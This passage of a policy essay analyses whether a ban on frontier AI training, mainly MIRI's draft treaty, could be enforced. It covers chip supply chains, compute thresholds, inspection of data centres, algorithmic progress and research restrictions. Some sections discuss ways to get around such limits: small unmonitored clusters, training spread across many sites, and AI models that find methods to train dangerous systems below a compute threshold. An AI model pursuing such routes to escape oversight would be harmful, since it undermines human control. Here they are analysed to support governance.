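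A delay can also become permanent if a better alternative arrives in the meantime. Stem cells made from skin became such an alternative to cloning human embryos, at least for medical purposes. A long pause on frontier AI might give researchers time to develop narrower systems that can do most of the same tasks. Demand for the forbidden systems would then depend on how much the narrower ones could not do.

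Demand can also return. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity for its data centres from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The owner began preparing to restart the reactor.

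## Whether frontier AI can be separated from ordinary computing

A ban on frontier AI can stay narrow only if governments can tell frontier training from other computing, and can cut off the equipment it uses without cutting off everyone else's. How well they could do this depends on how much frontier training has in common with other computing. Satellite pictures, for example, reveal a large data centre but don't show whether its chips are training a frontier model or forecasting the weather.

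### What a frontier model needs

An AI chip has two main parts. Logic dies, which are small pieces of silicon, do the calculations. High-bandwidth memory, made of several memory dies stacked close to the logic, supplies the data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the parts. Chipmakers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much a few suppliers dominate each step. Epoch AI estimated how much of the output went to the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025. The table combines these figures with others from Epoch AI and MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

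| Input | Who supplies it | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of them | Makers of other advanced chips, such as those in phones |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% | Many industries; the AI designers took only about 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it | Few others; the AI designers took over 90% |
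| Advanced packaging | TSMC does about 90% | Few others; the AI designers took over 90% |
| AI data centres | Five American companies own 71% of AI computing power | Cloud customers of every kind |
| Electricity | Many companies | Everyone; data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 |
| Software and methods | Companies, universities and volunteers | Anyone who builds or studies AI, including narrow systems |
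| Researchers | About 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are crucial | Any employer that wants skilled programmers |

These figures bear on whether governments could restrict AI chips without also restricting the chips in phones and hospital scanners. Limits on high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would affect mostly AI, while limits on logic dies or EUV machines would affect everyone who buys advanced chips. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into making AI-relevant chips, which would be hard to keep narrow because some of the same processes make smartphone chips.

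Even the special memory is not completely separate from ordinary computing. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026) reports that the three big manufacturers have moved much of their best production capacity from ordinary memory to the kinds that AI data centres buy. High-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. A ban on frontier AI might therefore make memory for home computers cheaper, at least at first, and it might also reduce the load on the electricity grid. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

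Akimitsu compared industries using a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174, while cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150. A regulator would therefore have fewer companies to watch among makers of chip components than among AI developers. When Akimitsu counted frontier models by country instead of company, the score rose to about 5,500, because most developers are in the United States or China.

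Akimitsu also explains why losing an input can matter more than paying extra for it. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal chipmakers need in tiny amounts. Even a large rise in its price would barely change the cost of a chip, but without gallium, chipmakers could not make the chips that need it. Matthew Barnett's hardware calculation treated a ban as a price rise that cheaper computing would eventually cancel. But if governments refused to supply EUV machines to anyone who broke the rules, a rule-breaker with enough money would still have to learn to build the machines. *The Closing Window* notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

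Knowledge is much harder to withhold than chips. The MIRI team estimates that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Most plans for a ban therefore begin with chips.

### How AI chips differ from other chips

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It performs about 10^15 operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same computing speed. By January 2026, the H100 accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue.

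An inspector could tell a current AI chip from a phone chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and by circuits that specialise in multiplying grids of numbers, the main calculation in a neural network. But the MIRI team concedes that there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other chips, and that engineers can use some other chips for AI. Its draft therefore counts the total computing power of a group of chips rather than relying on the manufacturer's label.

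This works well while computing power at the limit costs far more than a household can afford. The draft sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That price would have to halve about eight times to reach $2,000, the price of a good home computer, which would take 16 to 24 years at the rates Barnett used. The coalition would then have to raise the limit, hold back chip development or start monitoring home computers.

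### The rules in MIRI's draft

A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the draft treaty. Its main provisions on chips and training are these:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance and could use only methods on an official list.
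- Smaller training runs would need no permission.
- Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.
- People could go on running existing models, and the coalition could exempt activities such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing.

The ban on training would be strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times the permitted computation.

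The 16-chip limit follows from the limits on training. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small, unmonitored group of chips could therefore do harmless work, but a forbidden training run would be impractically slow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and shows that other plans set different limits. The table converts the limits from three of these proposals into numbers of H100s, assuming that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

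| Plan | Bans training above | Begins to oversee chip clusters at about | Time for a cluster of that size to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 100 H100s | 300 years |
| Aguirre's plan | 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 30 years |

If MIRI's draft left clusters of 1,000 H100s unmonitored, as Aguirre's plan does, their owners could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days. A low limit on training therefore requires inspectors to monitor much smaller computers, many of which are not used for frontier AI. A higher limit would let inspectors ignore those computers but might allow someone to train a dangerous model.

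### Locating the chips that already exist

Each member country would have 120 days to find and register every group of chips above the limit. Governments could require owners to report their chips, offer to buy chips, check sales records and interview people who build data centres. They could find the biggest facilities quickly because they are conspicuous and many are already public knowledge.

The main difficulty is finding smaller facilities. The MIRI team thinks it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Its own limit of 16 is well below that. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly think satellites can reliably pick out facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but that smaller ones increasingly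 resemble ordinary commercial buildings.

The number of places to check also grows as smaller data centres are included. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, so checking those would be a similar-sized job. By the same estimate, between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these contain few or no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

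Records of who bought the chips help considerably. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. But it has matched only 15% of the chips to specific facilities, although it looked only for large facilities and had no legal powers.

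Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding unknown chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the permitted clusters get smaller. But if governments tracked all new chips, they would need to do most of this searching only once. AI chips typically last only a few years, so any that the search missed would gradually wear out or fall behind newer ones. The risk from undiscovered chips would be greatest in the early years of an agreement, especially if a country had stockpiled chips before joining.

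### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the production of its logic and memory through packaging and testing to its installation in a registered data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap total production, so that no country could accumulate a large stock and then leave the agreement.

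Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain workable even if the limit on clusters falls. A factory able to make frontier AI chips is currently too large and complicated to build in secret. Even if simpler factories became sufficient, they would still be larger and easier to find than the computers they supplied. China is developing its own supply chain, which means more factories to inspect, but the MIRI team still considers monitoring quite feasible.

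The small number of suppliers also gives a few governments a great deal of influence. Taiwan is the most awkward case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. The MIRI team cites the precedent of Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement that also involves the United States, even though Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

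### Telling training from other work

Once the chips are in known places, inspectors have to find out what they are being used for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses checks that governments could introduce within about a year, grouped by whether they establish where the chips are, who is using them, or what they are used for. MIRI's draft concentrates on location and use. It suggests resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating declared computations to see whether the results match.

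A large difference in data speed helps inspectors tell training from inference. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a large model have to exchange data much faster than chips that run one. If operators joined the chips with slower cables, they could serve an existing chatbot's users but not train its successor. *The Closing Window* cautions that this distinction depends on current methods and might become less clear.

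AI training can be harder to tell from other demanding computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish it from climate simulation, financial modelling or molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as the user's records. The MIRI team would also allow restrictions on the numerical precision of chips, since scientific simulations often need more exact numbers than AI does.

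The MIRI team doubts that governments could do all this remotely with today's chips, which are not secure enough. It expects chipmakers would need two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable government. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access. If they still could not be confident, the operator would have to switch the chips off, which would also cut off everyone who relied on them for permitted work.

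The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to run. If a model could design its own successor, inspectors would have to monitor its use as well as its training. According to *The Closing Window*, such a model might run on only a few chips, compared with the 10,000 to 100,000 needed to train it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would check users' requests and the model's answers for forbidden research. The software would provide high confidence only if it covered virtually all the clusters able to run such a model, so inspectors would be monitoring the ordinary use of AI.

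The MIRI team wrote that models in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to create this problem. Somebody would have to reassess this for the best models available when an agreement began.

### Burdens outside frontier AI

Most people could keep their phones, home computers and existing chatbots under MIRI's draft. But several groups that have nothing to do with superintelligence would face new rules:

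- **Scientific computing centres.** The draft's definition of a cluster that needs monitoring includes "every supercomputer". Weather services and physics laboratories would have to declare their machines, admit inspectors and obtain approval before moving AI chips.
- **Universities and small companies.** An owner with more than $500,000 worth of AI chips might have to move them to a shared facility and use them over the internet. The MIRI team does not consider this too onerous, because cloud customers already work this way.
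- **Developers of medium-sized models.** A drug company planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and data, which might include confidential medical records. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run. An exemption could relax these rules, but either government could veto it.
- **Cloud companies.** OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also serve many other customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.
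- **Armed forces and intelligence agencies.** They might have to prove to a rival that their data centres were not training AI. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites.
- **Countries outside the agreement.** They would normally be unable to buy AI chips. Members would also need permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which manufacturers introduced around 2011.

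The last rule would affect ordinary computing the most, because many everyday products contain such chips. The rule would matter little if nearly every country joined, as the MIRI team hopes, but it would also restrict much of the electronics in countries that stayed out if there were many of them.

For members, the burden would resemble the inspections that chemical companies accept under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although AI chips are a much newer technology and inspections might expose more valuable secrets. The restrictions would reach further than a rule for a handful of AI laboratories, but not nearly as far as the police state Barnett feared. The chip industry would also lose business. The components of AI chips cost their designers about $52 billion in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before, according to Epoch AI.

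### Easy to single out, or too widely used to control

Vaynman and Volpe argued that arms control is hardest when a technology has many uses and observers cannot easily tell the military ones from the civilian ones. Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), in which "GPT" stands for "general-purpose technology", applied their theory to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many purposes. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, considered these models highly integrated into the economy and usually hard to classify as civilian or military. For example, a model trained to help doctors diagnose patients might also help medics on a battlefield.

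Hickey then assessed each input to AI development separately. An outsider has almost no chance of telling military algorithms from civilian ones, and little chance with training data. Hickey rated computing power somewhat easier to distinguish, at low to medium. Governments can track large quantities of advanced chips, and the chips' power and cooling needs may show that somebody is training a large model. But governments also have many innocent reasons to buy chips, which are used in phones, games and financial systems. Hickey concluded that restricting computing power is "a coarse tool" that often reduces civilian and military capacity together.

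Frontier AI is easier to distinguish from ordinary computing than military AI is from civilian AI. Under a treaty that bans only military AI, inspectors would have to work out what people intended to do with a model, which is a serious problem. A ban on frontier training avoids much of this problem because inspectors would have to establish the size of a training run, which they can measure, rather than its purpose. Under MIRI's draft, a run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal whether a general or a hospital had ordered it.

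People who think control is feasible can also point to the supply chain. Few profitable technologies have had so many bottlenecks, and some of these are in components that other industries hardly use.

Sceptics can reply that the finished chips are useful to almost everyone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls computing power much more dual-use than the explosive material in nuclear weapons, or even the machines that make DNA. Unlike an inspector at an enrichment plant, one in a cloud data centre might get close to the confidential data of banks, hospitals and armies. Businesses also have more to lose from mistakes or delays as they come to depend on AI.

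Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different rules. A ban on very large training runs restricts an activity that inspectors can distinguish from other computing, even though the equipment has many other uses. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, this resembles the limits on warships, which governments could check without inspecting every shipyard closely. A ban on dangerous uses of existing models would be more like controlling biological weapons, because the forbidden work can look like ordinary research and almost anyone might be doing it. Governments therefore have a much better chance of keeping a restriction narrow if they impose it before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

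The United States and China would still have to agree to give each other access. Koopmanschap and Barten studied only whether enforcement is technically possible, and did not work out how the two countries would check each other's domestic inspections. They warn that legal, commercial or sovereignty concerns might block an agreement before any technical limit does.

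## Whether a limit on computation survives better algorithms

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would stay fixed while developers learned to get more out of each operation. This is called algorithmic progress, and it can come from better network designs, training data or ways of adjusting the weights. Researchers usually measure it by how much the computation needed to match an existing model falls each year. If that computation fell by a factor of three each year, a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP two years ago would take 10^25 now.

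### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic improvement range from about 3 to 60 times a year, according to *The Closing Window*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about six times a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. To compare old and new models, they first needed a single scale, because most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and calculated the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test that best explained the scores. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

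They then assumed that a model's capability, *C*, depends on its training computation, *F*, and on the quality of its methods, *b*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The constant *k* measures how much capability developers gain by adding computation. It is hard to estimate because developers usually enlarge their training runs and improve their methods at the same time. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated it from three families of Llama models. Models within a family use the same methods and data and differ mainly in computation, so computation should explain the differences in capability. The average *k* was 0.168.

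Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant, ln *F* would have to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. That means dividing the computation by e^1.77, or roughly six, each year.

The estimate is shaky because each Llama family contained only four models and gave a different *k*. Llama 2 implies progress of 4× a year, the original Llama 5×, and Llama 3.1 20×. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from 1× a year, which would mean no progress, to 50×.

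Estimates also differ because researchers measure different things. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central figure rose from six to nine. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured money instead of computation and found that the price of running a model, rather than training one, fell 5 to 10 times a year for a given test performance. Cheaper chips and competition between companies account for part of that drop.

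Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that saves almost no computation at 10^20 FLOP but saves three quarters of it at 10^25. If developers discover such a design and then build much bigger models, people who later estimate its effect will attribute to it a gain that came partly from the bigger models.

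### The evidence from late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predicted samples of the company's own code after pretraining. The measure, called loss, falls as prediction improves. In an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR titled *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

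Loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, so this does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suspects that OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump comes mostly from a backlog of research, and the new pace won't last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, expects progress to keep accelerating but notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar loss. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure.

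Two broader indexes of capability, one of them based on Ho and colleagues' method, show no matching jump. METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The OpenAI data give good reason to expect uneven progress, but not to replace the sixfold estimate with a much higher one.

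Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 were each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had overestimated the company's computation and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He warned that a rule set at 10^26 FLOP could miss powerful models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for laws on large developers, though it expects this to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

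"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Anthropic's largest models had probably used more than 10^26. A threshold at that level might therefore still catch the best models but miss others close behind them.

### How long a threshold lasts

If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, and must fall by a factor of *G* to come under a limit, it will take ln *G* / ln *r* years to do so. The table applies the formula to the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which bans training above 10^24 FLOP and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalent chips unmonitored.

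| Change in what a capability requires | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| From 10,000 chips to 16 | 5.9 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |
| From 16 chips to 1 | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 8 months |

If algorithms improved threefold every year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need just one after 8.4 years. This assumes that the rate stays constant, that chips don't improve and that each run lasts equally long. Better chips would shorten the time a little. At the historical rates Matthew Barnett used, the same money buys only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as much computation each year, so algorithms have recently mattered far more. At those rates alone, it would take decades for the computing power of 10,000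 chips to cost what one chip costs now.

Training a capability with less computation than the limit matters only if the capability is dangerous. If the Claude models of 2026 are safe enough for anyone to have, it does no great harm if people can train equally capable models on 16 chips. The concern for the treaty is the first model that could cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to train. If it would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, the requirement would fall below 10^24 FLOP after 8.4 years if better algorithms cut it threefold each year, or after 5.1 years if they cut it sixfold.

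Governments could keep lowering the limits, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a 16-chip limit would have to drop to five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. The MIRI team thinks that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. The MIRI team doubts that anyone could monitor them all, and considers it morally undesirable to try.

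### MIRI's restrictions on research

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. The team calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but sees no way to avoid it, because developers who could not use more computation would improve their methods instead.

Steady improvement in algorithms would at least give inspectors some warning. The team is more worried about sudden advances, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By one estimate, it cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Someone might also find a completely different approach to AI that needs too little computation for the limits to apply.

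The draft would restrict research on more capable or more efficient general-purpose AI, on training methods that evade the limits, and on better AI chips. An international office would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The MIRI team hopes for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but accepts that the rules may have to be fairly broad within the field.

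Restricting the publication of general methods but not specific applications would require officials to tell the two apart. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. An official reading the paper that year could reasonably have classified it as translation research and allowed its publication.

The number of people affected depends on how far the monitoring goes. The MIRI team estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Its rough guess is that top AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, based on published contributor lists, which name about 2,700 people at six developers. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory thought fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge budget to develop a frontier model. Monitoring everyone at the main chip companies would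 add about a million people, so the team suggests watching the companies instead of individual employees.

Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. To reassure other countries, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. The official list of methods for medium-sized models would also help, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

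The MIRI team also suggests paying AI researchers to do other work. From 1994, an international centre kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so they would be less tempted to sell their knowledge. AI researchers can earn far more than those scientists could, so the same policy would cost more per person, but few people work at the frontier.

These checks are best at finding large projects. If a secret programme hired many well-known researchers, their absence elsewhere would be obvious. The MIRI team admits that a few people with ordinary computers might work on a new approach unnoticed. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories.

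### Free speech and the nuclear precedent

Matthew Barnett objected that stopping algorithmic research would mean suppressing what most people regard as free speech. Under MIRI's draft, a professor could break the law by teaching a class or publishing a proof, and Chinese officials could question American scientists about their work. Even a narrow rule might deter people from legal research that resembled what it banned.

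The MIRI team answers that democracies have restricted knowledge before. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, a principle known as "born secret". The principle applies even to people who work something out without seeing a government document. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the principle violates the right to free speech.

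The law is 80 years old, and the United States has not become a police state because of it. Physics research continued, and in 1954 Congress relaxed the rules so that private companies could build nuclear power stations. This is decent evidence that a country can keep one part of a science secret without closing down the rest.

The nuclear rules are limited evidence that secrecy would work for AI, because they continued a wartime project that had been secret from the start, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for decades. MIRI also cites the old American controls on encryption, but those failed because people could easily copy the programs.

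Leaks would also do more damage in AI than in nuclear weapons. Someone who learns how to design a nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but a good enough training method would reduce the need for chips, the one ingredient of AI that governments can control.

The MIRI team responds to the broader fear of authoritarian government by arguing that the current course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed it, leaving perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. The team would limit abuses of the treaty by defining official powers narrowly, making them transparent and dividing them among several countries. This is a strong reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade those who consider it unlikely and see only the loss of academic freedom. Both groups can agree that the harm done by the rules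 depends on how long they last and how far officials stretch them.

### What governments could not undo

*The Closing Window* is by Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher who also worked on the draft treaty. He asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later decided they had to. He describes 15 ways this could happen, sorts them into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

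| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI and heavier use of inference | Training spread across many sites; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that operates without human help | | |
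| Politics | | Dependence on AI; shifts in world power | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Everything in the "almost impossible" column is either knowledge or software, which people can easily copy and can't reliably destroy. A government can't make researchers forget a better algorithm, for example. Most of the reversible problems are political. A government that refuses inspections this year may accept them after a frightening accident.

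These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Company lobbying, for example, might be harder to reverse than he thinks if the companies become much richer. The basic contrast still seems right, and it gives governments a reason to act on algorithms earlier than on politics.

Developers are also learning to spread a single training run across many sites, which would make it harder to judge the size of a run from the size of any one site. Peter Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

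He warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends preparing early. Governments could track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop monitoring technology and require companies to report what their models can do. None of these measures would stop AI development by itself. They would be much cheaper than a ban, although some of the money would be wasted if governments never wanted one.

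### AI that does AI research

Peter Barnett thinks restrictions on research would be far less effective once AI models could do the research instead of people, because inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists but not every copy of a program. A model that was not dangerous itself could still undermine the limit on computation by finding methods that let somebody train a dangerous one below it.

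Companies have a strong incentive to build research models, and the danger is less obvious than with a model that can design a weapon. Deleting a research model afterwards would not solve the problem, because other countries could not be sure that every copy was gone. Developers make many copies on different machines during training, and the weights of the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

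AI already speeds up this work. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day to its software as they had before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied coding tools had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and inspectors can still interview researchers who use AI. But these gains are a reason to revisit the MIRI team's August 2025 judgement that people could safely keep running existing models.

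It may be hard to tell when a model has become too good at research to leave unmonitored. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Would progress slow under a ban?

Progress would almost certainly slow as the field lost money, talent and computing power. A ban on publication would also make it harder for researchers to build on one another's work.

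Improvements that help mainly in large training runs would lose some of their value too. Davidson thinks this effect is small in the figures AI companies probably use, since they compare each model with a recent one. In his illustration, a threefold yearly gain shrinks to 2.5 times if computation stays level. The effect could be greater under MIRI's ban, which would cut the largest training runs well below their present size. Ho and colleagues suggest that methods might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to check.

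The ban could last longer if algorithms improved more slowly. If the yearly improvement fell from a factor of six to 1.5, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would still require more than 10^24 FLOP for 11 years instead of 2.6. With a factor of 1.2, that period would be 25 years. To extend it to 50 years, governments would have to hold the improvement below about 10% a year.

Slower investment might be enough for a pause of a few years. A ban meant to last for decades would also need the research restrictions, and they would have to be extremely effective. They would be most likely to work if governments imposed them while people still did most of the research. Once the permitted models can make discoveries themselves, progress could continue even after most researchers have left the field.

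## Whether stopping frontier AI would stop progress elsewhere

A ban on frontier AI could slow other industries that had come to depend on it, even if inspectors left those industries alone. Many supporters of a pause say they favour technology and economic growth and are making a single exception for AI. Some opponents reply that this will become less believable as AI accounts for more of the economy's growth. They compare pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, since electricity was only one technology but most inventions of the following century needed it.

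A ban on electricity in 1880 would have hurt very few people at the time, because hardly anyone used it. Nearly all the harm would have come later, as people went without the things electricity would have made possible. The comparison between stopping frontier AI and banning electricity is therefore mostly a prediction about what AI will become, and it depends on a theory of economic growth.

### Why AI might come to produce most growth

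In standard growth models, output depends on machines, workers and technology. Companies can buy more machines but can't increase a country's population the same way, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. In one common version, output is proportional to *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is the stock of machines and *L* is the number of workers. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output.

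AI that could do any worker's job would remove this limit, since investors could enlarge the workforce by buying chips. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy invests a quarter of its output, that each dollar's worth of machines and AI produces 50 cents of output a year, and that 5% of this stock wears out annually. The stock and output would both grow by 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 7.5% a year. If technology improved until each dollar's worth produced a dollar a year, growth would reach 20%. AI systems might make those improvements themselves, so growth could keep accelerating. By comparison, average American income has grown about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI* (2026).

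The argument has some historical support. Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculated that American private business would have had essentially no productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, even with machines and workers improving at their historical rates. Automation matters so much in their account because machines improve faster than people, so the economy gains whenever a task moves from a person to a machine.

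But a freeze on frontier AI would be almost the reverse of that experiment, in which Jones and Tonetti let the machines improve but stopped people from finding new tasks for them. Under a freeze, the models would stop improving, but people could still give them new tasks, and ordinary automation would continue.

The same paper also gives a reason to expect slower growth than the simple model predicts. Tasks are complements, meaning each is more valuable when the others are done well, so the slowest ones hold back total output. If AI could design a thousand drugs a day but hospitals could test only ten a year, patients would get at most ten a year. Growth would explode only if AI could do nearly everything, including physical work.

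Electricity is an awkward comparison for AI. Discover's *AI will drive explosive growth in the global economy* lists electricity and computing among the inventions that changed the world without causing explosive growth, because other constraints held the economy back. Income kept growing at roughly 2% a year while Americans wired their homes and factories. Perhaps growth would have fallen below 2% without electricity, in which case a pause in electrification would have been very costly. Even so, someone who expects AI to multiply the growth rate by ten must think it will be much more important than electricity was.

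People who expect AI to replace most labour still disagree about when. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Matthew Barnett thought American economic growth would probably first exceed 5% a year between 2035 and 2040, while Ege Erdil, later his co-author on the Mechanize essay, put it between 2055 and 2060. Erdil thought AI would find common sense and routine physical work harder than specialised skills such as mathematics. AI's large advances in mathematics during 2026 are consistent with both views.

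Many economists expect much less from AI in the near future. Conversable Economist describes an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that predicts only a modest contribution from AI in the medium term. Building data centres has made up a large share of recent American growth, but that share may overstate how much the economy already relies on AI. The journalist Matthew Yglesias objects to simply subtracting this spending to estimate growth without it. Some of the money, builders and electricity would presumably have gone to other projects.

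### Losing AI, freezing it and forgoing it

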